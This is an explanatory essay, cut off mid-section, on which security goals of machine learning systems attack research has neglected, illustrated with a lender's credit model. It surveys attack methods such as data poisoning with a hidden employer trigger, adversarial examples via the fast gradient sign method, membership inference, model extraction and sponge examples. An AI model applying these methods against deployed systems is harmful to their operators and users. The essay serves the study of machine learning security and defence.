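# Security goals of machine learning systems beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability, and which of them attack research has neglected

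## What is a security goal, and what does the classic triad leave out?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To predict who will repay a loan, a lender collects records of past loans, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program until its predictions fit those records. Engineers call the resulting program a model. People attack these systems, like other software, to steal something, change a result or stop a service. Most research on these attacks sorts them by whether they break confidentiality, integrity or availability, which security specialists call the triad.

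Older standards for computer security include properties beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability, such as accountability, non-repudiation, authenticity and assurance. Auernhammer, Tavakoli Kolagari and Zoppelt reported in a 2019 review that published attacks on machine learning had not covered all of them. Because lists of these properties differ, one has to establish what the properties are before asking which ones researchers have neglected.

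A security goal is a property that a system should keep even when someone tries to break it. For example, wrong predictions from a lender's credit model are a security problem if a competitor tampered with the model, but a quality problem if they began because the economy changed. *A Reference Model of Information Assurance & Security* (Cherdantseva and Hilton, 2013) similarly defines a security goal as the ability of a system to resist a particular category of threats. It also distinguishes goals, such as confidentiality, from the measures that serve them, such as encryption.

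### Parts, adversaries and threat models

An attacker can target five parts of a machine learning system. The training data are the examples the model learns from. The model consists of the numbers set during training and the code that applies them. Inputs are the cases the model receives in use, such as a loan application, and outputs are what it returns, such as a score or a refusal. The records are whatever someone has written down about the other four parts, such as which data went into training, which version of the model ran on which day, what it received and returned, and who changed a setting. Hardly anyone looks at the records when all goes well, but in a dispute they may be the only evidence. The operator, the party that runs the model, normally controls them.

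An adversary is anyone who tries to break a security goal, and an attack is the attempt. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the European adoption of the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, defines an attack more specifically as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal, gain unauthorised access to or make unauthorised use of an asset. That definition does not fit well when an operator keeps its data safe but falsely denies that its model ever refused a customer, because the operator has done nothing unauthorised to any asset.

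An attack does not require malice. Gary Stoneburner, an engineer at NIST, the United States standards institute, puts the word "attack" in quotation marks for this reason in *Underlying Technical Models for Information Technology Security* (2001). His criterion is intention, and staff often bypass a control on purpose just to get their work done. He defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger, and a threat as the potential for that to happen.

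A threat model describes who the adversary is, what they want and know, and which parts of the system they can access. One lender can have several threat models. An applicant sees only the output. A data supplier can change the training data but may never see the model. An employee can edit settings and perhaps logs, and the lender itself can change everything. The choice of threat model determines which security goals an analyst considers. An analyst who considers only outsiders will miss the possibility that an operator lies about its own records.

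### The three goals of the triad

Confidentiality requires that private information reach only people authorised to have it. Suppose an adversary can submit applications to the credit model and read the scores. Models are often more confident on examples they were trained on, so an unusually confident score for a particular man may reveal that his loan was in the training data, and hence that he once borrowed from this lender. This attack, called membership inference, does not require access to the database.

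Stoneburner divides integrity into data integrity and system integrity. Data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation in storage, during processing or in transit. System integrity means that the system performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation. Poisoning, which means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves, damages both. For example, an adversary might add a few hundred invented loans to the lender's records, all repaid on time by employees of one fictitious company. A model trained on those records could learn to approve anyone who names that company as their employer.

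Availability means that the system works promptly and authorised users get service. A model that reads applicants' bank statements may need far more computation for some documents than for others, and an adversary who sends many documents that need a lot of computation can leave honest applicants waiting.

*The Evolution of Information Security Goals from the 1960s to today* (Cherdantseva and Hilton, 2012) traces the triad to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that security specialists distinguished three categories of threat: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. The triad's name came later, from the Johnson Space Center in 1986 and 1987. According to the paper, the people who came up with the name wanted terms that business and engineering managers would find easy to understand, and did not mean them as a precise or complete definition.

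The ranking of these goals has also depended heavily on who was paying for computers. In the 1950s and 1960s computers were rare and expensive, and the main concern was keeping them working reliably. Military agencies sponsored most of the research before the early 1980s, and they cared most about keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued in 1987 that commercial users feared unauthorised changes to their books more than disclosure, and integrity became a higher priority. The Morris worm, which disrupted the internet in 1988, raised the priority of availability. By 2001 Stoneburner wrote that availability was frequently an organisation's foremost goal and that confidentiality often came third.

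Nearly all of these definitions use the word "unauthorised". The triad presupposes someone who grants authorisation, in practice the system's owner or operator, and it protects that party's arrangements against everyone else. This works when the owner is the one who needs protection. It works badly when two parties distrust each other, and it hardly applies when the concern is the conduct of the party with full authorisation.

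### The longer lists

The 2018 edition of the standard from ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies, defines information security as the preservation of the triad. A note adds that authenticity, accountability, non-repudiation and reliability "can also be involved", so the definition does not require them. The British standard behind this family of standards listed only the triad in 1995, and Cherdantseva and Hilton found that the four other goals had been added by 2005. The 2014 edition, as reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Information Security*, has the same note.

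The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2018 text in July 2026 and, according to its foreword, is no longer a terminology document. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27000*, a specialist commentary, counts twelve defined terms, down from dozens. The draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote in 2025 defines information security by the triad alone, with no note, and does not define any of the four additional properties. The certification body DQS, however, describes the published edition as placing further emphasis on authenticity, accountability and non-repudiation. DQS quotes no wording for this, and the draft does not support it, although a committee can still change a text between draft and publication.

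ISO27001security attributes the cut to a general ISO policy on glossaries and notes that the official definitions remain in ISO's and IEC's online databases. IEC's database, Electropedia, still lists the same four properties in a note to its entry for information security, so the cut is not a judgment on them, whatever the final wording.

In NIST Special Publication 800-33, Stoneburner lists five security objectives of equal standing, which are the three in the triad plus accountability and assurance. Accountability requires that the actions of an entity, which may be a person, a process or a device, can be traced uniquely to that entity. A password shared by three analysts doesn't meet this requirement, because it can only narrow an act down to the three of them. Assurance is justified confidence that the other security goals are met. Stoneburner bases that confidence on the required functions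 being present and correct, enough protection against honest mistakes, and enough resistance to deliberate penetration or bypass. He treats assurance as a matter of degree, since different systems need different amounts.

Stoneburner's scheme also includes non-repudiation, one level down, as a service that supports accountability. It means that a party cannot successfully deny an action it took, so senders cannot deny having sent a message and receivers cannot deny having received it. The difference between accountability and non-repudiation matters in a dispute. A log that only the lender can edit may be enough for the lender's investigator to find out which employee changed a setting, but it will not persuade a court if the employee says that the lender wrote the entry afterwards. Similarly, a customer who sent in a corrected income statement wants proof that the lender received it.

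NIST withdrew Stoneburner's publication on 1 August 2018 because its model predated the institute's Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Framework. The publication now has only historical standing, but its definitions are still unusually clear.

Donn Parker, a security consultant, criticized the triad more directly. In 1998 he called definitions of security limited to it dangerously incorrect and proposed six elements, adding possession, authenticity and utility. Possession means holding and controlling information. A thief who steals an encrypted copy of a credit model violates possession even if he never reads the file. Utility means usefulness for a purpose, and an encrypted model loses it if the lender loses the only decryption key.

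Parker's third addition, "authenticity", has different meanings in different lists. For Parker it means conformity to reality. ISO/IEC define it as the property "that an entity is what it claims to be". A false loan history that comes from the named credit bureau is authentic under the ISO/IEC definition but not under Parker's. The same can be true of training data, since a supplier can put a genuine signature on poisoned examples. The narrower ISO/IEC sense is more useful for sorting attacks. In that sense, a thing is authentic if it is what it claims to be and comes from the source it names, and false content from a genuine source is a separate problem.

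Cherdantseva and Hilton compiled their 2013 list by collecting goals from the literature and removing duplicates. They found the same goal under several names, conflicting definitions under one name, and measures listed as goals. They removed the measures and kept any goal with a unique name and a unique meaning that made sense in systems engineering. The final list has eight goals: the three in the triad, accountability, auditability, authenticity (which they join with trustworthiness), non-repudiation and privacy. Privacy in their list means that a system obeys privacy law and lets individuals control their personal information where feasible. It is broader than confidentiality, because an authorised employee can misuse personal data without disclosing them to anyone. Their definition of non-repudiation is broader than Stoneburner's. It requires legally valid proof that an event did or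 did not occur, or that a party did or did not take part, so it would also protect an innocent party against a false accusation.

One definition of auditability is a system's ability to continuously monitor every action by humans or machines within it, with no way to bypass the monitoring. This covers an operator monitoring its own system but leaves out the person who most often needs an audit, an outsider with no control over the monitoring. Under a stricter definition, an outside party can check how the system behaves and get a true answer. A lender with complete internal monitoring could fail this stricter test by showing a regulator a different model from the one it uses on customers.

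Reliability, the last of the four properties in the ISO/IEC note, means that a system behaves consistently and as intended. Its place among security goals is the least certain of the four, because systems usually become unreliable without anyone attacking them. It becomes a security goal when an adversary tries to make the system unreliable.

STRIDE, which Microsoft uses in its secure software development process, lists threats rather than goals. The initials stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that one does not have). Because repudiation is on the list, an engineer who works through it has to ask who could deny having done something with each component. The triad, the most popular list of goals, does not prompt that question. STRIDE is more complete than the triad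 on this point, although Cherdantseva and Hilton argued in 2012 that starting from goals is more thorough than starting from threats, on the grounds that a threat analysis is only as complete as the analyst's expertise.

| Security goal | ISO/IEC (2018 edition) | Stoneburner (2001) | Parker (1998) | Cherdantseva and Hilton (2013) | Matching threat in STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Information disclosure |
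| Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tampering |
| Availability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Denial of service |
| Accountability | In the note | Yes | No | Yes | None of its own |
| Non-repudiation | In the note | As a service | No | Yes | Repudiation |
| Authenticity | In the note | Authentication, as a service | Yes, as conformity to reality | Yes, with trustworthiness | Spoofing |
| Reliability | In the note | No | No | No | None |
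| Assurance | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| Auditability | No | Audit, as a service | No | Yes | None of its own |
| Privacy | No | Transaction privacy, as a service | No | Yes | None of its own |
| Possession | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| Utility | No | No | Yes | No | None |
| Authorisation | No | As a service | No | No | Elevation of privilege |

No item outside the first three rows is a full goal in every column. Authenticity comes closest, but only because the lists use the word in different senses. The lists disagree partly about level, since several of Stoneburner's services are goals elsewhere. They also disagree about substance. Parker leaves out accountability and non-repudiation because his six elements describe the condition of information, whereas accountability concerns what people and machines did. Cherdantseva and Hilton think any such list, including their own, is complete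 only until a new threat creates a new goal.

### How the goals depend on one another

Some of the goals in the table depend on one another. Stoneburner illustrates the connections with the password to the superuser account, which has unlimited rights over a machine. If that password leaks, confidentiality is lost, and whoever finds it can bypass the mechanisms that guard integrity. If integrity is lost, nobody can trust that the mechanisms guarding confidentiality still work.

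Accountability depends on both confidentiality and integrity. Suppose the lender's system signs every log entry with the secret key of the employee who made the change. If an analyst's key leaks, that breach of confidentiality lets whoever finds the key alter the credit model and frame the analyst by leaving log entries in the analyst's name. If someone rewrites the logging program to skip certain changes, the loss of system integrity leaves a log that looks complete but is worthless. Availability depends on confidentiality and integrity in the same way.

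Stoneburner does not say that accountability depends on availability, which seems to be an omission. An adversary can also make an act untraceable by deleting the log, or by flooding it until the oldest entries drop out, and Stoneburner himself classes unauthorised deletion of data under availability.

Assurance and the other four goals depend on each other. A designer first chooses a target level of assurance, then reaches it by meeting the functional requirements of the other four goals with sufficient quality, so confidence in a system depends on how well it meets those goals. Stoneburner also holds that the other goals are not met without assurance. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a system can be secure even if nobody has shown that it is. It is still sound practical advice, because an operator with no grounds for confidence cannot tell a secure system from an insecure one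 that has not yet been breached.

Accountability requires confidentiality and integrity, but the two together do not provide it. A system can keep all its data secret and unaltered and still be unable to link an action to a person if its designers did not build a way to do so.

### A refusal that nobody can trace

Consider a lender that buys its credit model from a software firm, which trained the model on repayment histories from a credit bureau. The lender's analysts set the score below which the system refuses an application, and brokers enter applications for customers. A nurse with a steady income and no debts applies through a broker, and the system refuses the application.

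She complains, and the lender's security team checks the system against the triad and finds no violation. Nobody without authorisation has read her data or anyone else's. The model file matches the copy the firm delivered, and there is no sign of an unauthorised change to any stored record. The service was running normally and answered within a second.

The refusal was still wrong, and at least four parties could have caused it. The bureau may have attached the defaults of someone with the same name to her file. The firm may have trained the model on too few people in her circumstances. An analyst may have raised the cut-off that week, or the broker may have left a zero off her salary.

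The lender cannot settle any of these questions from its records. Three analysts share one account, so the lender can trace a change to the cut-off to the account but not to a person, which is a failure of accountability. The broker's form keeps no signed copy of what he typed, so the lender cannot refute him if he denies typing the wrong figure, and he cannot clear himself if he typed the right one. This is a failure of non-repudiation. Nothing ties the bureau's file to this nurse rather than to her namesake, which is a failure of authenticity. When a regulator asks to see the decision again, the lender runs the application through the current model and the application passes, but this reveals nothing about the version that refused her. The lender's managers point to their clean security review, but it gives them no grounds for confidence on any of these points.

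Under the broader ISO/IEC definition of integrity as accuracy and completeness, someone could object that records this thin already lack it. That would not settle whether accountability is entirely a matter of integrity, and calling the problem a loss of integrity would not recover the evidence. Stoneburner notes that non-repudiation services typically operate at the point of transmission or reception, which has already passed for the nurse's application.

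Four careless parties could produce the events in this story without an adversary. But an analyst who wanted to refuse one particular person could use the shared account to raise the cut-off for an hour. He properly holds the rights to do this, and he would not need to violate any of the three goals that the security team checked.

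## How have published attacks been sorted by goal, and which goals had few or none?

The lender's security team looked for unauthorised access, unauthorised changes and downtime in the nurse's case, and found none. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use the triad's terms differently. In much of their work, wrongly rejecting a legitimate request violates availability, even if the service answers within a second and every file is intact.

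### Sorting attacks by the errors they cause

This usage comes from work on filters, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, which sort everything that arrives into harmful and harmless and let only the harmless through. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave a preliminary taxonomy of attacks on such systems. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gave a fuller version, which sorts attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, in which the adversary controls some of the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit errors the model already makes. The second, specificity, runs from attacks on one input to attacks on a broad class of inputs. The third is the security violation, which is either integrity or availability.

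A filter's integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and its availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. Letting a harmful input through (a false negative) violates integrity, while blocking a harmless one (a false positive) tends to violate availability.

One of the 2010 scenarios is a causative attack on integrity, in which a spammer targets a filter that periodically retrains on new mail. He first sends harmless messages built from the words of his planned advertisement. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so once it has learned that the second is harmless, it may let the first through. In the availability version, the adversary sends spam padded with words common in ordinary mail. The filter learns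 to associate those words with spam and blocks the victim's real mail.

Both words have moved away from the meanings Stoneburner gave them. For him, integrity concerns whether anyone has altered a system's data or interfered with its workings. A spammer who misspells a drug's name to get past a filter leaves its code and parameters unchanged, and the filter runs as built. Barreno and colleagues still count the filter's wrong answer as an integrity violation. One could stretch Stoneburner's system integrity to cover this case, since it requires a system to perform its intended function, but he ties it to unauthorised manipulation, and sending an email requires no authorisation.

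The meaning of "availability" has shifted further. A filter that blocks all ordinary mail has lost availability in the new sense, even if it runs perfectly and answers in a millisecond. Some versions of the taxonomy count an attack against availability only if it causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes useless, so blocking a single message is not enough. Even among researchers who sort attacks by goal, then, a loss of availability can mean that one legitimate input was blocked, that the model is too inaccurate to use, or that the service is down.

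A two-class filter can be wrong in only two ways, so the scheme has a place for every attack that works by causing errors. Denial of service without wrong answers fits too, because Barreno and colleagues say only that availability attacks usually work through false positives. But the axis omits confidentiality, so it has no place for attacks that only extract information. Membership inference and model copying, for example, cause no errors and deny nobody service. Barreno and colleagues treat the adversary's knowledge as a capability. They assume that the adversary knows the training algorithm and often much about the training data, because it is safer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one.

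They also take the defender's point of view throughout. To simplify the explanation, they assume that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker, and the defender is the party that runs the filter. That is reasonable for spam, but it means an operator who deceives others about its own system cannot be classed as the adversary.

In this vocabulary, an analyst who raises the lender's cut-off for an hour to refuse one applicant would be making a targeted attack on availability. The attack doesn't quite fit the influence axis, because the analyst changes a setting and not the training data. The label fairly describes what happened to the applicant, but it would not help anyone find out which of the three analysts did it.

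### Adding confidentiality and privacy

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) restored the full triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability in *SoK*, and added privacy as a fourth property. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security.) The revised version, presented at a European security conference in 2018, keeps the same four. Attacks on confidentiality expose the model or its data. Attacks on integrity make the model produce outputs the adversary chooses. Attacks on availability keep legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or using the system's features.

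Confidentiality and privacy overlap heavily here, and in the 2018 version Papernot and colleagues separate them by asking who distrusts whom. An owner who distrusts its customers wants to keep the model confidential because it is valuable property. Customers who distrust the owner want to keep their data confidential from the owner, and they want privacy against attacks by other customers. The paper lists data owners, system providers, consumers and outsiders as the parties to a system, and allows that any of them may be untrustworthy. This improves on a scheme in which the operator is always the victim. However, Papernot and colleagues treat an untrusted owner as a danger because it sees its users' data, and they do not discuss the danger that it falsifies its own records.

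Papernot and colleagues had more trouble defining availability, which they call "ill defined" for a model in isolation. A model is a function that returns an output for every input, and only the system around it can be slow or unreachable. They describe the aim of an availability attack as making the model inconsistent or unreliable, which is close to what ISO/IEC call reliability. Some effects also fall under both integrity and availability. Their discussion of integrity includes attacks that lower a model's confidence, with the example of an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above a certain confidence. They also list reduced confidence among the aims of availability attacks.

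The reasoning behind one of their examples changed between the 2016 and 2018 versions. An adversary shows a self-driving car something that makes it stop immediately. This was a denial of service in 2016 because it would stop highway traffic, and in 2018 because the owner could not use the car. Both reasons are right, but they concern different systems and victims, so whether an attack threatens availability, and whose, depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

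The line between integrity and availability is also partly a matter of degree, as a result from learning theory shows. Papernot and colleagues report a theorem by Kearns and colleagues about an adversary who can modify a fraction β of the training examples. To achieve an error rate of ε, any learning algorithm needs

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε).

If a lender can tolerate one wrong prediction in ten, ε = 0.1, so the adversary must control no more than 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the examples. Rearranging the formula shows that when the adversary controls a fraction β of the examples, the achievable error is at least β / (1 − β). If β is one third, this is 50%, which is no better than random guessing on a two-class problem. As poisoning increases, the damage grows from some wrong answers, which sounds like a loss of integrity, to a worthless model, which many researchers would call a loss of availability,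 with no point in between at which it becomes a different kind of attack.

The experiments in the survey have the same ambiguity. Biggio and colleagues degraded support vector machines, an older type of classifier, by flipping training labels. They had to flip about 40% of the labels when they chose them at random, but about 30% was enough for a similar loss of accuracy when they chose examples that the model classified confidently. Papernot and colleagues discuss this work under integrity, but the attack lowers accuracy in general and doesn't produce a particular output chosen by the adversary.

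### Where the published attacks fell

The survey lists availability among the adversary's goals, but its table of attacks on models already in use has columns for integrity and privacy and none for availability. The table appears in both versions of the survey and, according to its caption, represents the threat models that researchers had explored. The discussion of attacks during training likewise has headings for integrity and for privacy and confidentiality, but not for availability.

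Counting each cited work once, the 2016 table holds 17 works, 13 under integrity and 4 under privacy. The 2018 table holds 21, about two thirds of them under integrity. These numbers are small, and Papernot and colleagues say they chose seminal and representative works, so the shares reflect their selection rather than the whole literature. The counts also leave out poisoning, because the table covers only attacks after training. They are reasonable evidence of what specialists thought was the core of the field in those years, but too weak to support more exact claims.

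Most of the integrity column consists of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The fast gradient sign method, by Goodfellow and colleagues, is one way to make them. The adversary computes how the model's error would respond to a small change in each feature of the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and then shifts every feature by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. In symbols,

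x* = x + ε · sign(∇J),

where x is the original input, x* the altered one, ε now stands for the size of the shift, and ∇J is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. A model with close to the best accuracy of its day on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images that this method produced. Another method, by Papernot and colleagues themselves, changed only 4% of an image's features on average and got the model to name a digit of the adversary's choosing 97% of the time.

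The privacy column is more mixed. It includes membership inference, for which Shokri and colleagues trained imitations of the target model to learn how its confidence differs between examples it was trained on and examples it wasn't. It also includes model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's predictions. Papernot and colleagues point out that inversion usually recovers an average of a class rather than a particular record, so it is most convincing when each class is one person. A third attack in the column is model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues treated a model's answers as equations and solved them for its parameters, although this is hard to scale when the service returns only a label, without probabilities. Extraction takes the owner's property and need not reveal anything about a person, so by the survey's definitions it belongs under confidentiality.

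At least one attack in the integrity column is also an attack on authenticity, which the longer lists define as an entity being what it claims to be. Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on the frames of a pair of glasses, and a face recognition system misidentified the person wearing them. Sometimes, though less reliably, they could choose whom the system would mistake the wearer for. If the system controls a door, this is impersonation, and it would count as spoofing in STRIDE. Papernot and colleagues correctly write that such attacks affect the integrity of the authentication process, but their table has no authenticity column, so a reader might conclude that nobody had published an attack on authenticity.

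The same attack shows that a type of error doesn't always correspond to the same security goal. Papernot and colleagues describe the attack as inducing false positives and class it under integrity, whereas Barreno and colleagues usually associate false positives with availability. The difference comes from the meaning of "positive" rather than from any real disagreement about the attack. In a spam filter, "positive" means that the message is harmful, and in face recognition it means that the face matches, so a false positive blocks an honest sender in the first system and admits an impostor in the second. Anyone who sorts attacks by error type must first check which class the designers called positive.

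### Accountability as explanation

The survey does include accountability, but as an aim of defences. Papernot and colleagues define it as explaining why a model produced a particular output, "also known as transparency", and discuss it together with fairness. They mention banking and healthcare as fields where it matters, and say that European data protection law may require companies to provide explanations.

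This differs from Stoneburner's accountability, which concerns tracing an act to whoever did it. An explanation of the nurse's refusal might show that her stated salary counted most against her, which would lead the lender to the broker who typed the figure. It would not show whether he typed it wrongly or someone changed it later. If an analyst had raised the cut-off, an explanation of the score would not reveal that either. Conversely, a lender could trace every act to a named employee and still not know why the model gave the score it did.

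The techniques that the survey lists under accountability are for looking inside models. One measures how much each input influenced an output. Another constructs the inputs to which a model, or a part of it, responds most strongly. Papernot and colleagues warn that these methods also help adversaries, because whoever understands how a model decides can attack it better. They cite influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples affect a prediction, and which researchers had already used to design poisoning attacks. The survey treats accountability as something defenders want, but does not include it, non-repudiation, auditability or assurance among the goals that an adversary might want to violate.

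The survey also treats fairness as an aim of defences, and it comes slightly closer to treating fairness as an adversarial goal. Papernot and colleagues note that a dishonest data collector might manipulate training so that the model discriminates against certain groups. This describes an attack on fairness, but they do not include fairness in their list of adversarial goals.

### The 2019 review

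Auernhammer, Tavakoli Kolagari and Zoppelt (2019) sorted published attacks by whether they occur during or after training and by the security goals they affect. Their review, *Attacks on machine learning: Lurking danger for accountability*, appeared in the proceedings of the 2019 AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety. They concluded that the literature had not considered all the goals, and that some, including accountability, are difficult to assess, probably because some models are black boxes.

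Barreno and colleagues took the usual approach, starting from what can go wrong with a filter and naming the results integrity and availability. In their review, Auernhammer and colleagues instead asked which goals each attack affects, which reveals the goals that few or no attacks affect. This approach also allows one attack to count under several goals, as the printed glasses do.

The review describes its list of attacks as non-exhaustive, so the list can show that attacks on a goal exist but not that there are none. It could also include only work published by the beginning of 2019. The review separately reports when no paper considers a goal and when a goal is hard to assess. If no paper considers a goal, the remedy is to look for attacks on it, but if a goal is hard to assess, researchers may already have published attacks that violate it without anyone being able to tell. For accountability,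 the review reports that assessment is difficult, which does not show that accountability is safe or that nobody has attacked it.

### Attacks that use up computation

Researchers did eventually develop attacks on availability in Stoneburner's sense. Sponge examples, described in 2021, are inputs that make a model do far more computation than usual. For instance, a model that writes its answer piece by piece works longer on a long answer, so an adversary can search for short inputs that produce long answers. Such an attack slows the model down, raises the electricity bill and makes other users wait, but accuracy figures would not reveal this damage because the answers may still be correct.

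Papernot and colleagues had already included reduced speed in their definition of availability attacks in 2016, five years earlier, but their table contained no attack of that kind. The gap reflected what researchers had tried and was not evidence about whether such attacks would work. One case does not show that every neglected goal is equally vulnerable, but it is a good reason not to treat an empty column as a sign of safety.

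*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2023), a survey that follows the ISO/IEC 27000 standards, covers recent methods in its taxonomy of threats, including sponge attacks and two newer uses of poisoning, one to exhaust a system's resources and one to make it leak information. Together with the older kinds, poisoning can threaten integrity, availability or confidentiality, so the goal of an attack can't be determined just from the fact that it uses poisoning. The new methods that the survey singles out all threaten goals within the triad, although the edition of the ISO/IEC standard in force at the time also mentioned four other goals.

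The NIST (2023) taxonomy arranges attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST built it by surveying the research literature and kept its terminology consistent with that literature, which helps readers understand the papers. Because the taxonomy depends on what researchers have chosen to study, it is likely to omit goals they have neglected.

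The table below classifies seven attacks under the two most explicit schemes. The last column classifies them by the definitions in the longer lists of security goals.

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | Further goal at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spammer disguises words until a filter passes the message | Integrity | Integrity | None |
| Poisoned training mail makes a filter block ordinary messages | Availability | Availability by definition, but they discuss poisoning under integrity | Reliability |
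| Printed glasses make a face recognition system accept an impostor | Integrity | Integrity | Authenticity |
| An outsider infers whose records were in the training data | No place | Privacy | Privacy |
| A customer reconstructs a model from its answers | No place | Confidentiality by definition, but in the privacy column | Possession |
| Inputs use up a system's computation | Availability | Availability, with no column in the table | None |
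| An employee edits a log so that a colleague appears to have changed the cut-off | No place | No place | Accountability |

The edited log in the last row is an ordinary breach of data integrity by Stoneburner's definition, of a kind that security specialists have worried about for decades. It falls outside Papernot and colleagues' scheme because they define attacks on integrity in terms of the model's outputs. The employee's false entry changes only who gets the blame, and the model still gives every applicant the same score.

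## What does accountability require of a trained model, and how can it be attacked?

An employee who edits a log to blame a colleague attacks accountability in Stoneburner's sense, which is the ability to trace acts to whoever performed them. The word also has a social sense. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question and judge it.

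A system can have either kind of accountability without the other. A lender may be able to trace every change of its cut-off to a named analyst, but if nobody outside the firm can demand the log, the lender does not have to answer to anyone for those changes. A regulator can fine the lender for wrongly refusing a nurse's application even if nobody finds out whether an analyst or a broker caused the refusal. The two are still connected, because a forum that relies on a bad trace will judge the wrong party.

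*SoK: Machine Learning Governance*, a later survey by Papernot and colleagues with Varun Chandrasekaran as first author, covers both senses. Their earlier survey treated accountability as explanation. Here it means attributing a model's failures to its owner and users and establishing what each is responsible for, with audits to find unnoticed failures. This requires that people can make "unforgeable and undeniable" claims of ownership about a model and its training data, because nobody can hold a firm accountable for a model without proof that it belongs to the firm. Undeniable claims require non-repudiation and unforgeable claims require authenticity, so accountability here depends on two other goals outside the triad.

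### The parties behind one decision

The governance survey lists end users, model owners, model builders, data collectors, adversaries and a trusted arbitrator, and notes that one organisation may have several of these roles. Adding the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, helps with tracing because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour after the original trainer has delivered it.

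| Party | In the lender's case | An act that someone may need to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The credit bureau | Delivering repayment histories, some of them invented |
| Trainer | The software firm | Choosing the data and the training procedure |
| Fine-tuner | A consultancy that adapts the model to the lender's region | Further training that adds or removes a behaviour |
| Operator | The lender | Setting the cut-off and choosing which version runs |
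| User | The broker | Entering the nurse's details |

To trace a bad decision back to a data supplier, an investigator has to establish which version of the model made the decision and on what input, which training examples made the model behave that way, and who delivered those examples. The evidence must also be convincing even if the supplier denies everything.

Good record-keeping can handle most of this, but it cannot identify which training examples are responsible for a given output. A log entry links one act to one person, whereas training blends all the examples into the same set of numbers, so any of them may have contributed. Security specialists call this problem dependency explosion. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) had already connected it to accountability and also proposed research on reliable records of compromise.

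### Three ways to fail

Suppose that the invented loans to employees of a fictitious company came from one of the lender's data suppliers, and that the lender has lost money on applicants who named that company. Accountability can now fail in three ways:

- The culprit is not found, because the investigator cannot tell which supplier delivered the invented records.
- An innocent party is framed, for example because the culprit delivered the records under a rival's name.
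- The culprit denies the act. The investigator has the right supplier, but the supplier says that the lender's own staff added the records after delivery, and nobody can prove otherwise.

These failures need different measurements. Recall is the share of guilty parties that an investigation finds, and the false accusation rate is the share of innocent parties that it accuses. Both are needed, since an investigator who accuses everyone has perfect recall. Neither measures whether a culprit can credibly deny responsibility, which depends on whether an outsider can check the evidence.

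### Is accountability only the integrity of the log?

Accountability depends partly on the integrity of the log, since finding a culprit means looking up who did what. Protecting that integrity addresses the employee who edits an entry. But a log that nobody has altered can still fail in at least three ways, which is a reason to treat accountability as a separate goal.

The log may be incomplete. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 public machine learning projects on GitHub. All the projects showed some concern for principles such as fairness and privacy, but their developers did not log the metrics associated with those principles. An auditor could not use such a log to determine whether a model had treated one group worse last March, even if nobody had altered the log. Public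 projects may differ from a bank's internal systems, so the study is evidence that the gap exists but does not measure how common it is among lenders.

A log may also link an act to the wrong party. The lender's shared account is a simple case, and Li and colleagues give a more complicated one. They built a film recommender in which nine components, called routes, each nominate films, and later stages merge the nominations and display ten. *Mary Poppins* did not make one user's list. One route had never nominated it, and switching off that route alone changed nothing. Switching off three other routes also left the film out, but then switching off the original route as well brought it in at sixth place, because that route had been helping competing films.

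Li and colleagues count a component as responsible if it becomes decisive after some set of other changes that leave the outcome unchanged. In their experiments, switching off one component at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the cases that were responsible by that standard. A route that matters only when three others are off arguably bears little responsibility, and their method does assign less responsibility when more changes are needed. Still, someone relying on an accurate record of which route nominated which film would have cleared that route entirely.

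Finally, a log that nobody has tampered with can still contain false entries made by someone with valid credentials. If an analyst finds a colleague's computer unlocked and uses it to change the cut-off, the system correctly records that the colleague's account made the change. A supplier can also sign invented loans with its own key.

A defender of the argument could reply that integrity should include completeness, correct identities and true content. Accountability would then be a kind of integrity, but only because the definition had been widened to include everything accountability requires. Even that would not be enough for a trained model, because a perfect log would show who delivered each of a million loan records, but not which records caused the model to approve employees of the fictitious company.

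### Tracing poisoned training data

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) developed what they believe was the first method for tracing poisoning in deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most modern machine learning. The investigator starts with one misclassified input, the wrong label the model gave it, the model itself and all of its training data. The method then removes groups of innocent training examples until only the poisoned ones remain.

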